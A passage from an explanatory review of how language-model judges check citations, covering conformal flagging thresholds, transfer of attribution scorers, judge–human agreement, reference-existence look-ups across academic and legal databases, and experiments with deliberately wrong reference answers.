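3. It therefore cannot be higher than the 90th labelled score, and the system flags it.
4. This happens with probability 90/100.

In general the probability is k/(n + 1), and rounding k up makes this at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise the probability, because the system also flags scores equal to the threshold. The proof does not require the judge to be accurate or its scores to be true probabilities. The guarantee also holds for a poor judge, but the system then has to flag many more good citations.

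The "+ 1" in the formula matters when there are few labels. With 25 labelled bad citations, the formula sets the threshold at the 24th score, which caught 92% of new bad citations in the researchers' tests. Without the correction, a threshold at the 90% mark of the same 25 scores caught only 85%. With fewer than nine labels, the formula gives a position past the end of the list of scores, so the developer can meet a 10% tolerance only by flagging every citation.

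The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. With 99 labels, the threshold's actual catch rate varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a developer who aimed for 90% could easily end up with 87%.

When the researchers set the threshold for a 90% catch rate, the system flagged 3% of the citations written with OpenScholar's prompts and 6% of those written with PaperQA2's. For each flagged citation, the system runs a keyword search for a better passage among those the answering model had retrieved, and the judge checks the replacement before the system changes the reference. If none passes, the system marks the citation as unverified and leaves it for a person to review. In most real cases, none of the retrieved passages supported the claim.

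### When the guarantee fails

The 90% figure came from easy examples. To set the threshold, Goo and colleagues made bad citations by pairing claims from the QASA dataset with other passages from the same research paper. Most of these passages had little to do with the claim, and the judge gave them an average score of 0.20. Real miscitations are often closer to the topic. The judge's scores averaged 0.50 on 71 SciFact passages that people had labelled as not supporting the claim.

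The easy bad citations and the SciFact ones differ too much to satisfy the assumption of exchangeability. A threshold of 0.42 caught 90% of the easy ones but only 37% of the SciFact ones. Raising the target did not solve the problem, since a threshold that caught 98% of the easy ones caught 61% of the SciFact ones. The SciFact passages contradict their claims while discussing the same subject, so Goo and colleagues regard them as close to a worst case and expect real systems to fall between the two sets.

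The researchers could restore the 90% catch rate by using the SciFact passages to set the threshold instead, which raised it to 0.83. The system would then have flagged about 46% of the citations in the scientific answers for a person to review. The remaining problem is the judge, which often gives bad citations in these answers the same scores as good ones.

A developer therefore needs labelled bad citations from the system that the judge will check. Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 of that system's flagged citations. But that sample omits bad citations that the judge scored too highly to flag, so a threshold based on it will be too low. The developer should sample from all the citations, which is expensive when most of them are good. If 5% are bad, finding 99 bad ones means labelling about 2,000 citations, which would cost about $2,000 at a dollar each. The developer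 would have to repeat the labelling whenever the answering model changed enough to make different kinds of mistakes.

### Scorers that work on one dataset and fail on another

A similar problem affects the choice of judge. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight automatic scorers on four of the collections in AttributionBench. The scorers are programs and small models that are cheap to run and return a number instead of a written verdict. The paper also tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge on a sample of 480 claims. The table gives some of the resulting AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

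| Collection | Average length of evidence | Entailment classifier | BERTScore | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 103 words | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 82 words | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 174 words | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| LFQA | 321 words | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The entailment classifier, which tests whether the claim follows from the passage, was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but no better than chance on LFQA. BERTScore, which measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning, had the opposite pattern. MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents, was the most consistent of the eight.

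The classifier may have failed on LFQA partly because it was trained on short texts and LFQA's passages average 14 sentences. HAGRID also has long answers, but its quoted evidence is short, and the classifier was again the best scorer there, at 0.80. Length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because among passages of 89 to 180 words the classifier scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA.

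Ding and colleagues then chose a scorer as a developer might, by taking the one with the best average on three collections and using it on the fourth. Its AUROC was on average 0.17 below that of the best scorer for the fourth collection. If they had used MiniCheck on every collection, the gap would have been only 0.04. They recommend testing several scorers on a labelled sample of the material to be checked.

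Claude Opus 4.8 always scored well above chance, and on ExpertQA it did much better than any of the eight scorers. But it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the claims. Its prompt also included only the first 1,500 characters of the evidence (roughly 250 words), so the average LFQA passage was cut short. Goo and colleagues warn against truncating passages, which they found made the rate of unsupported citations several times higher.

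### Why agreement with people varies

The same researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 to label 160 of the claims. The two models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47). Other studies have found judges that agree with people almost as well as people agree with one another.

*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked citations in Chinese legal research reports. Its judge decided whether a report described a law or court case faithfully, including its conditions and exceptions, and whether the source supported the report's point. A legal expert labelled a sample of the same citations. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had a judge decide whether short, exact quotations supported medical claims, and compared the judge with two annotators on 70 of them.

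*L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) is a system that answers questions about US law with citations to web pages. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the citations.

| Study | What the judge read | Kappa with human labels | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | A short quotation | 0.81–0.86 | 0.85 |
| Li, Xie and colleagues | A law or court case | 0.80–0.92 | 0.73–0.83 |
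| Leung and colleagues | A web page | 0.58–0.70 | – |
| Ding and colleagues | Extracts from web pages | about 0.47 | – |
| Yuan and Wang | A web page or a search extract | 0.46 | – |

The most obvious difference between supplying a quotation and checking live web pages is that a quotation ensures the judge and the human read the same text. In Yuan and Wang's study, the judge and the human annotator opened live pages at different times and from different networks. Of 20 pages that the judge had reached, 15 failed to open for the human. The judge had also marked as unreachable 10 of the 15 pages that the human reached.

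On 65 claims labelled by a human annotator who did not know the judge's verdicts, the judge agreed with the annotator at a kappa of 0.46. This was below the 0.55 that Yuan and Wang had set beforehand as the minimum for trusting the judge's labels. The judge had agreed more closely with Claude Haiku 4.5, a second judge from another developer, at a kappa of 0.66 on 57 claims. But Yuan and Wang had chosen those claims from cases where the system had already found the cited page, so both judges were reading the same text.

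When Yuan and Wang left out every claim that either side marked as unreachable, the kappa rose to 0.52, still below the minimum. Only 35 claims remained, too few to tell 0.52 from 0.55 or even from 0.66. Claude Opus 4.7 also opened the pages for the annotator, picked out passages and suggested labels, so the check was not purely human. Yuan and Wang therefore treat the human check as a stress test and ask readers to trust only comparisons between systems that the same judge scored. Even those comparisons are reliable only if the judge's errors do not favour one system over another.

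Shared rules also raise agreement between judges and human labelers. *LegalCiteTrust* worked with legal experts to refine its definitions, the judge's instructions and the treatment of borderline cases, using examples separate from the final test. The expert who led this work then labeled the final test. The judge agreed with this expert at a kappa of 0.84 on whether a report described a law faithfully, while a second expert who had been less involved agreed with the first at only 0.73. The judge had evidently learned the lead expert's way of applying the rules. Li, Xie and colleagues therefore describe the result as agreement with their protocol, not as proof of legal truth.

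The choice of test cases also affects a judge's score. *GANDR* (2026), which checks claims in legal answers, reports that its judge found 87.5% of the claims that needed attention, and that 80% of its warnings were justified. Two annotators with legal training labelled the claims, and the researchers scored the judge only on the 131 where the annotators agreed. This left out roughly one claim in nine, probably including many of the hardest. Some human checks are also very small. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) measured agreement among three annotators on ten legal citations from each of two datasets.

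Kappa depends on the mix of cases. The test of medical quotations deliberately included 30 that the judge considered fully supporting, 30 partly supporting and 10 neither. In contrast, nearly all of Goo and colleagues' 300 citations looked supported. AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 92% of them, but their kappa was only 0.26, because two judges that accept almost everything would agree nearly as often by chance. Equally good judges can therefore have a low kappa on ordinary citations and a high one on a balanced test.

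Most of the remaining disagreement is about partial support. In the test of medical quotations, the judge differed from one annotator on six quotations and from the other on eight. It was stricter every time, usually calling a quotation partial support when the annotator called it full support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on answers from 45 systems and also found that most disagreements were over passages that supported a sentence only in part.

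Some of the disagreements in that comparison arose because people labeled carelessly. They sometimes marked a passage as giving no support because they had not read it closely, or as giving full support when it contained nothing relevant. When another person reassessed a set of disputed cases, that person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge. Low agreement with a single set of labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge is inaccurate, unless someone has checked the disputed cases against the sources.

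## Judging whether a reference exists, with and without a look-up

Whether a paper was ever published is usually a matter of record, while people can disagree about whether a passage partly supports a claim. Researchers have given the existence check to models working from memory, models with web search, and systems that query a database of papers or court decisions.

### Asking a model about its own references

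An early method used no outside evidence. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) questioned a model about references it had written itself. They asked it several times who wrote a given work, then compared the replies. The method treats inconsistent author lists as a sign that the model invented the reference, as Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hallucination Detector*.

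This works because remembering and inventing produce different patterns of answers. If a model names possible first authors with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, two independent replies agree with probability

agreement = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

For a famous paper, the model might name the right author 95% of the time, so two replies would agree at least 90% of the time. For an invented title, it might choose among 50 equally plausible surnames, so two replies would agree only 2% of the time.

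Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they repeatedly asked 13 models for references on 40 computer science topics. All 13 repeated real titles more often than invented ones. For DeepSeek, the most consistent model, 100 real references contained on average about 42 different titles, compared with about 77 for 100 invented ones.

But agreement between replies only shows that the model keeps making the same guess, and the guess can be wrong. If one researcher dominates a field, the model may credit that person with any invented title on the subject. It may also have learned a mistake that many people copied. Xu and colleagues found 16 published papers that cited a paper on image recognition by the same wrong title, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations of that title. A model trained on those papers could repeat the wrong title every time.

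The method also flags some real papers as invented. If a model does not recall a real paper, its replies may vary as much as they would for an invented one, no matter how often the questioner asks.

### Thirteen judges that averaged worse than guessing

Xu and colleagues also used their 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, as judges. Each model judged 100 references from the study of published papers described earlier, 50 valid and 50 invalid. They told the models to accept a reference only if its title, authors, year and venue were all accurate. The table shows some of the results.

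| Judge | Valid references accepted, out of 50 | Invalid references rejected, out of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6 | 50 | 56% |
| Hunyuan | 19 | 29 | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 28 | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16 | 19 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 15 | 27% |
| Average of all 13 | 16 | 23 | 38% |

Only ERNIE scored above 50%, and it did so by rejecting 94 of the 100 references.

An average accuracy of 38% is too low to be explained by guessing, which would get about half of the references right however many the judge accepted. The judges accepted 55% of the invalid references but only 31% of the valid ones, so reversing every verdict would have raised their accuracy to 62%.

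The choice of references may explain part of this. The invalid ones had all passed peer review, and some were slightly altered versions of real references. The valid ones may have been unusually hard to recognise if they came from the references that the researchers' software had wrongly flagged. The judges and the researchers may also have applied different standards, because the software compared only titles. A judge following its instructions would reject a reference that gave the wrong year for a real paper, even if the researchers had labelled it valid.

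Skill at writing references did not carry over to judging them. When asked to write references, DeepSeek invented the smallest share, 14%, but it was below average as a judge. Hunyuan invented 95% of its references but was the second most accurate judge.

Xu and colleagues turned on web search and step-by-step reasoning for the judges through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They warn that these settings may not activate the companies' own search tools. They report the settings but not how many searches each model ran.

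Their other experiment suggests that most of the models searched little or made poor use of what they found. When the models wrote references, turning on the same two switches changed the share of invented references by less than one percentage point for nine of the 13 models. For GPT-5, the share rose from 43% to 59%. A model that looked up each paper before citing it should have invented far fewer. The 38% therefore shows how models performed with search nominally available, and is weak evidence about judges that read a database record.

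In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried several commercial models in chat interfaces that displayed the models' reasoning, and found that the models did not reliably search even when explicitly told to. A developer who wants a judge to look up references therefore has to run the search separately or check a log of the judge's queries.

### Matching titles against a database

To check references at scale, Xu and colleagues built a program called CiteVerifier, which always runs the look-up itself:

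1. A program called GROBID splits the reference into title, authors, year and other fields. If it fails, a language model does the splitting.
2. CiteVerifier looks for the title among references it has already verified.
3. It searches DBLP, a catalogue of computer science papers, and then Google Scholar.
4. If neither contains the title, it searches the web.
5. If that fails too, a language model rereads the original reference in case the first attempt garbled the title, and the search starts again.
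6. CiteVerifier compares the cited title with every title it found. If the highest similarity is above 0.9, it accepts the reference.

The similarity depends on the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other. A common formula is

similarity = 1 − (number of changes / length of the longer title)

The researchers chose 0.9 because only 0.4% of references in real papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of references written by models.

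A wrong title can pass this test. Changing "regular" to "irregular" in *Understanding the formation of Saturn's regular moons* adds two characters, for a total of about 55, so the similarity is 0.96. CiteVerifier would accept the altered title, and would also accept the correct title with invented authors.

Neralla and colleagues show that copied titles are common among fabricated references. Their checker uses a language model to split up each reference, finds the closest papers in Semantic Scholar, and scores the match from 0 to 100:

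score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The checker labels a reference "verified" if it scores at least 80 and "likely hallucinated" if it scores below 60. The researchers tested it on 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It marked 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial matches and 6 as verified. The titles averaged 62 out of 100 for similarity to a real paper's title, but the author names averaged only 8.

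Author names revealed the fabrications far more often than titles did, although the formula gives the title more than twice as much weight. When the checker cannot read the authors or journal, it uses the title score in their place, so one fabricated reference with a copied title and no readable authors or journal scored a perfect 100. The test contained no genuine references, so a checker that rejected everything would have caught all 100 fabrications.

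CiteVerifier's rejections were much less reliable where invalid references were rare. About half of the references written by the 13 models were invalid, and when people checked 400 that CiteVerifier had rejected, they found that 392 were invalid. But of the 2,530 references it flagged in published papers, only 739, or 29%, were invalid, while 1,301 were real and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources.

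The number of invalid references that CiteVerifier missed is less certain. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references it had accepted in published papers and found no invalid ones. But that result is compatible with an error rate of about 0.75%, which would mean some 16,000 missed references among the 2.2 million.

### Memory, web search and a database compared

In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) gave judges different access to the same references. They collected 982 real physics references and left 356 unchanged. GPT-4o-mini altered details in another 300 and rewrote the remaining 326 as plausible papers that did not exist. The judges had to sort the references into these three groups.

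CiteCheck, the researchers' own system, searches up to four scholarly databases for a paper with a similar title, and then the web if it finds none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the reference with the record found and scores the match from 0 to 10. CiteCheck labels the reference correct if the score is at least 7.25 and invented if it is below 1.25. The model checks again when a link leads to a real paper but the titles differ.

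The table compares the same Claude model with three kinds of access on 792 test references. The first three rows are F1 scores.

| | Memory only | Web search | CiteCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged references | 66 | 78 | 86 |
| Altered details | 58 | 74 | 82 |
| Invented works | 82 | 92 | 98 |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 82% | 89% |

Claude made about 237 errors from memory, 146 with web search and 88 as part of CiteCheck. Web search also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 65% to 74% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 56% to 79%.

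Memory was useful here, since a judge that called every reference correct would have been right only about 36% of the time. The models had probably seen many of these papers in training, because 85% were on arXiv, a large free repository. The invented works may also have been easier to spot than fabrications that had already got past peer reviewers.

The last step of the comparison changes more than access to databases. Khajavi and colleagues used 190 labelled references to set CiteCheck's two thresholds, which the other judges did not have. Giving Claude 27 labelled examples along with web search raised its accuracy to 83%, about six percentage points below CiteCheck. The databases, the thresholds and the second look could each explain part of that gap.

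In all three columns, references with altered details were the hardest to judge. A search usually finds the original paper, but the judge must then decide whether a missing author or a different year is an error or a difference in style.

### Clean references and messy ones

Real manuscripts contain abbreviations, missing fields and formatting errors that can make a genuine reference look false. Shi and colleagues tested their system, CiteAudit, on two collections of references. For the first, they took references from official bibliographic records and altered some of the titles, authors or other details. For the second, they collected references from papers and manuscripts and checked them by hand. In both, a reference to a real paper counted as "fake" if an important detail was wrong.

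| Judge | Altered records: fakes caught | Altered records: real ones rejected | Manuscripts: fakes caught | Manuscripts: real ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

GPTZero, a commercial detection service, caught the same share of fakes in both collections, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that their altered references resemble natural errors. But that comparison leaves out the real references, which GPTZero rejected nearly three times as often in the second collection. GPT-5.2 rejected none of the real references in the first collection and almost half in the second, while Claude's false alarms fell sharply. A test on clean records can therefore be very misleading about how many false alarms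 a judge will raise on manuscripts.

CiteAudit first compares a reference with those it has already verified, then searches the web, and finally checks Google Scholar and publishers' pages. Gemini 3 Flash compares the reference with the results and is not allowed to use its own knowledge. For academic works, every word of the title must match, but authors' initials are acceptable, and the year may differ by up to two if a preprint later appeared in a journal.

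These rules may explain part of CiteAudit's advantage, because the other judges may have used a different standard for which discrepancies are harmless and which are errors. Shi and colleagues also do not state which of the other models could search, so readers cannot tell from the table how much of the advantage comes from looking up references.

### Court cases that the database lacks

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI judges on 1,000 excerpts from American legal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT. They planted errors in half of the excerpts. These errors were citations to nonexistent cases, citations that paired one case's name with another's location, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated rulings. They also added 300 descriptions of rulings. Language models had written these descriptions,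 and most were wrong.

Five models searched for the errors in 390 test excerpts, first from memory and then with tools. With tools, they could take up to 30 steps per excerpt to search the web and to query and read CourtListener, a free database of court decisions.

| Model | Errors found from memory | Errors found with tools | Correct flags from memory | Correct flags with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
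| GPT-5 | 58% | 84% | 37% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 67% | 25% | 17% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 65% | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31% | 55% | 15% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 41% | 15% | 12% |

With the tools, every model found more errors, but for three of the five, a smaller share of flags was correct. Claude Opus 4.8, in Anthropic's Claude Code program with similar tools, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were correct.

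With tools, GPT-5 and Gemini found every non-existent citation and every wrong case name. The non-existent citations may have been too easy, because Liu and colleagues created them by naming series of court reports that do not exist, which a judge could notice without looking anything up. The wrong names are a better test of a look-up, because both the name and the location belong to real cases.

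Many of the false alarms came from gaps in the database. CourtListener had no entry for 2,854 of the 27,949 different citations in the original briefs, or about 10%. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. Gemini flagged 66% of them as errors, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%.

GPT-5 did better than Gemini partly because it kept searching when CourtListener had no entry for a case. For *Walters v. Benedict College*, a 2006 decision, it searched the web and found another federal court document that cited the case. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through other sources and left 33 undecided. Claude Code often searched for the decision itself instead of the citation number, which avoided false alarms but did not verify that the number was right.

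Persistent searching can also waste effort. GPT-5 repeated a failed citation look-up in 40% of excerpts and reached the 30-step limit in 30%. More than a third of the missed errors that the researchers examined were in citations GPT-5 had not finished checking when it reached the limit.

### What a missing record proves

A missing database record is weak evidence that a citation is invented when real but unlisted works outnumber invented ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are invented, and a database lacks a tenth of the other 950. A search will find no record for 95 real citations and the 50 invented ones. If a judge rejected all of these, about two-thirds of its rejections would be wrong.

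If a second database's gaps were independent of the first's, it would also lack about a tenth of those 95 real citations. Only about 10 real citations would then be missing from both, and the 50 invented ones would be a large majority of the citations found in neither. In practice, databases often leave out the same kinds of material, such as unpublished court decisions or old technical reports, so a second search usually helps less than this.

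In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) of GESIS, a German social science institute, tested five free tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand.

| Tool | Bad references caught, out of 33 | Real references flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

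Accepting all 104 references as real would have produced 71 correct verdicts. Only one tool, Hallucinator, did better, with 72. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from a single document, so the ranking of the tools could easily change on other papers. The false alarms are harder to dismiss, since every tool flagged more than a quarter of the real references.

Badalova and Mayr trace the tools' failures to several practical causes:

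- **Parsing:** Tools often misread references in PDF files, and some are sensitive to small formatting differences. A garbled title can make a real paper impossible to find.
- **Missing details:** An incomplete reference or database record leaves less to compare.
- **Thin coverage:** HalluCiteChecker, for example, searches only three collections, two of which specialise in computing.
- **Limits on access:** Databases restrict how many searches a program may run. Neralla and colleagues note that a blocked search can return nothing, which their checker scores as zero, the same as for an invented work.

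These failures can also hide a bad reference. Neralla and colleagues' checker accepted a fabricated one because it could not read the authors' names. In training, a judge that searches could pass such errors on to the answering model by penalising it for citing real but poorly indexed papers.

A search can also return a record of a paper that does not exist. Xu and colleagues describe a supposed 2018 article on computer hardware that appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it. They found no such article in the journal's archive, and the volume and page numbers did not fit. CiteAudit's judge therefore ignores results that only repeat a reference from another paper's bibliography. But a similar rule for court cases could have led GPT-5 to reject *Walters v. Benedict College*, which it confirmed through a document that cited the case. A court's reliance on an earlier decision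 is better evidence that the source exists than a reference an author may have copied without reading, so an AI judge has to distinguish between them.

### Look-ups first, models second, people last

One way to combine these methods is to run fixed look-ups first, have a model judge the cases they leave unresolved, and send the remaining, hardest cases to people. A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same record, and anyone can inspect why. A model can handle differences that need interpretation, such as a preprint whose title changed before publication.

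In the CiteCheck results, Claude made far fewer errors when it had a record to compare with the reference, which supports doing the look-up before the model judges. The legal tests support keeping the model as a second step, because an automatic rule that treated every missing case as invented would have wrongly flagged all 132 real citations that CourtListener lacked. The stronger models avoided most of those errors by searching elsewhere or withholding a verdict.

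But a look-up is rarely purely mechanical. Before searching, a program has to identify the title and authors in the reference, and several of these systems use a language model to do so. Neralla and colleagues found that their model could split the same reference differently on different runs, which sometimes changed the verdict even though the scoring rule was fixed.

Look-ups are also better at confirming references than at rejecting them. If a publisher's record matches the title, authors, year and venue, a model has little left to judge about whether the work exists. If the fields differ, a model can assess the difference. If the search finds nothing, the safest verdict is "undecided" until someone has tried other sources. When a real work is missing from the database, a judge that can answer only "real" or "fake" has to either guess or wrongly call it fake.

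Human reviewers may also fail to find sources that exist. Liu and colleagues report that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per search, so a person without a subscription may be unable to find the same cases the judge missed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers may have labelled some internal or poorly indexed papers as invalid.

How many cases people must review depends heavily on how strict the earlier steps are. CiteVerifier wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 acceptable references in published papers, partly because it ignored authors and years. Even so, its flags took 16 people about a month to review. CiteAudit checks more details, but it rejected 5% of the real references in manuscripts. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 110,000 of the 2.2 million references that CiteVerifier examined, which would take the same 16 people more than three years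 to review.

A model that screened the look-up's flags before reviewers saw them could reduce that work, but none of these studies measures how much. CiteVerifier's flags would make a good test because people have already labelled them. A useful judge would clear most of the 1,791 acceptable references among them without clearing many of the 739 invalid ones.

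## Experiments that change what the judge is shown

Scoring a judge against human labels shows how often it is right, but not why it reached its verdicts. A judge that accepts "Saturn has 146 known moons" with a citation to Blanc and colleagues may have found the number in the supplied text, remembered it from training, or followed a note saying that the citation was fine. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing one input and keeping the question and answer the same.

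### Judges that cannot answer the question themselves

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge needs to know the answer to a question to grade responses to it. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models answered all 200, and human annotators marked each response right or wrong. Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference answer, with one they had written themselves, or with one written by a person.

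The annotators had also marked each judge's own responses, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judges and the annotators.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, own reference | Could not answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
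| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Judges without a reference agreed with the annotators little more than chance would predict on questions the judges could not answer themselves. A judge that shares the answering model's knowledge gaps is therefore least useful on the questions that model is most likely to get wrong, as with references recalled from memory.

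Human references helped mainly because they were correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges reached an overall kappa of 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers and 0.46 with none. A developer could therefore have a model write the references and a person check them. The check is needed because 15 of the 40 references that came with the older test, all written by GPT-4, had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. The annotators also saw the human references, which may have raised their agreement with judges that saw the same text.

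Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, repeated the comparison with a much newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells whose answers a program could calculate from 45,441 device records. Qwen3-14B answered each question in six ways: once from memory, four times with different search methods, and once with a search plus database queries. The judges saw the question and answer alone, with the material the answering system had retrieved, or with the answer key.

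| Judge | Question and answer only | With retrieved material | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

These figures are also kappas, but they measure agreement with the calculated answers. The retrieved material barely helped Claude because it often did not contain the evidence. Claude received up to eight passages, which cannot confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. Even when the answer came from a single paper, Claude accepted 30% of wrong answers with the passages and 35% without them. Papers on solar cells report results for several devices, and a passage may not show which one the question is about.

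Claude's errors also nearly cancelled out. With the retrieved material, it rejected about 310 correct answers and accepted about 320 wrong ones, so its verdicts put the six systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%. A developer who checked only the overall figure would have thought the judge made almost no errors.

A record of how the system reached its answer helped the judge more than passages did. Without evidence, Claude accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from database queries. When it could read the queries and their results, it detected errors such as a query that calculated a mean instead of a median, and it accepted 26.0%. With the answer key, it accepted 0.8%.

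When Qwen3-14B judged without evidence, it accepted 67.9% of the wrong answers it had itself written from memory, compared with 45.7% of wrong answers from all six systems. It ranked the memory-only system first, although only 4.2% of that system's answers were right. The smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the same wrong answers. Claude accepted only about 7% of wrong answers from the five systems that did not query the database. But Claude is far more capable, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the Qwen judges sharing the answering model's training.

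### Replacing the reference with a wrong one

A judge given a correct reference answer may still grade partly from memory, which is hard to detect when its memory and the reference agree. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) made the two disagree by replacing the reference answers to questions from four datasets with wrong ones. For the question "Who is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*?", they changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. A judge grading by the reference should then accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

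Each of the 13 judges graded both answers against both references. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly chosen wrong ones. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The table splits the results for the wrong references by which answer the judge was grading.

| Answer being graded | Correct verdict under the wrong reference | GPT-4o right | GPT-5 right |
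|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Reject | 85.5% | 91.8% |
| The answer in the wrong reference | Accept | 14.0% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o rejected about 86% of the answers in both rows. It usually rejected both the true answer, which did not match the reference, and the false answer, which matched the reference but contradicted the model's memory. In effect, it accepted an answer only when the reference and its memory agreed. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%.

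The two models' errors would have opposite effects on a support check. Suppose a judge has memorized that Saturn has 274 moons and is given a paper that puts the number at 146. A judge like GPT-4o might raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct citation for "146". GPT-5 made fewer errors, and in most of them it accepted a true answer that the reference contradicted. CaLM is meant to avoid this kind of error by using a verifier that has memorized less.

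To test whether the judges' own knowledge caused the failures, Lee and colleagues selected questions on which a judge's answer differed from the dataset's and used the judge's answer as the replacement reference. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could therefore follow a replaced reference when it matched their own answers.

However, this test does not show that judges override every reference they disagree with. On the selected questions, the original reference conflicted with the judge's own answer, yet the judges graded about equally well with either reference. Their knowledge may have been weak on these questions, or their answers may have been close to the original ones. In one example, the original answer was "separationism" and GPT-4o's was "secularism".

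How strong the conflict is seems to matter more than whether there is one. Accuracy fell further when the wrong reference named a famous person rather than an obscure one, and further for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. It usually fell less when the wrong reference was plausible. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy on the SciQ questions fell by 22 percentage points instead of 49 when the wrong answers were plausible.

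When the researchers told GPT-4o to ignore its own knowledge and use only the reference, the 49-point drop shrank only to 34 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to override the reference.

### Whether a more capable judge follows the reference better

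Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as models become more capable, based on comparisons of models of different sizes. Random replacements in the general-knowledge set lowered accuracy by 24 points for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and by 30 points for the version with 32 billion. The ordinary versions of Qwen3 showed a similar pattern.

But GPT-5 is an exception, because its accuracy never fell by more than 3 points on any of the four datasets, whether the wrong references were random or plausible. The versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length also did better than the ordinary ones. The table shows how many points each lost on SciQ with random replacements.

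| Qwen3 model | Ordinary version | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 44 | 40 |
| 30 billion parameters | 49 | 14 |

Model size made little difference without training to reason and a large difference with it. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that making a model without this training larger does not make it follow the reference. Training to reason probably explains part of GPT-5's advantage, but OpenAI has not published enough about the model to rule out other causes. Asking GPT-4o to reason did not have the same effect.

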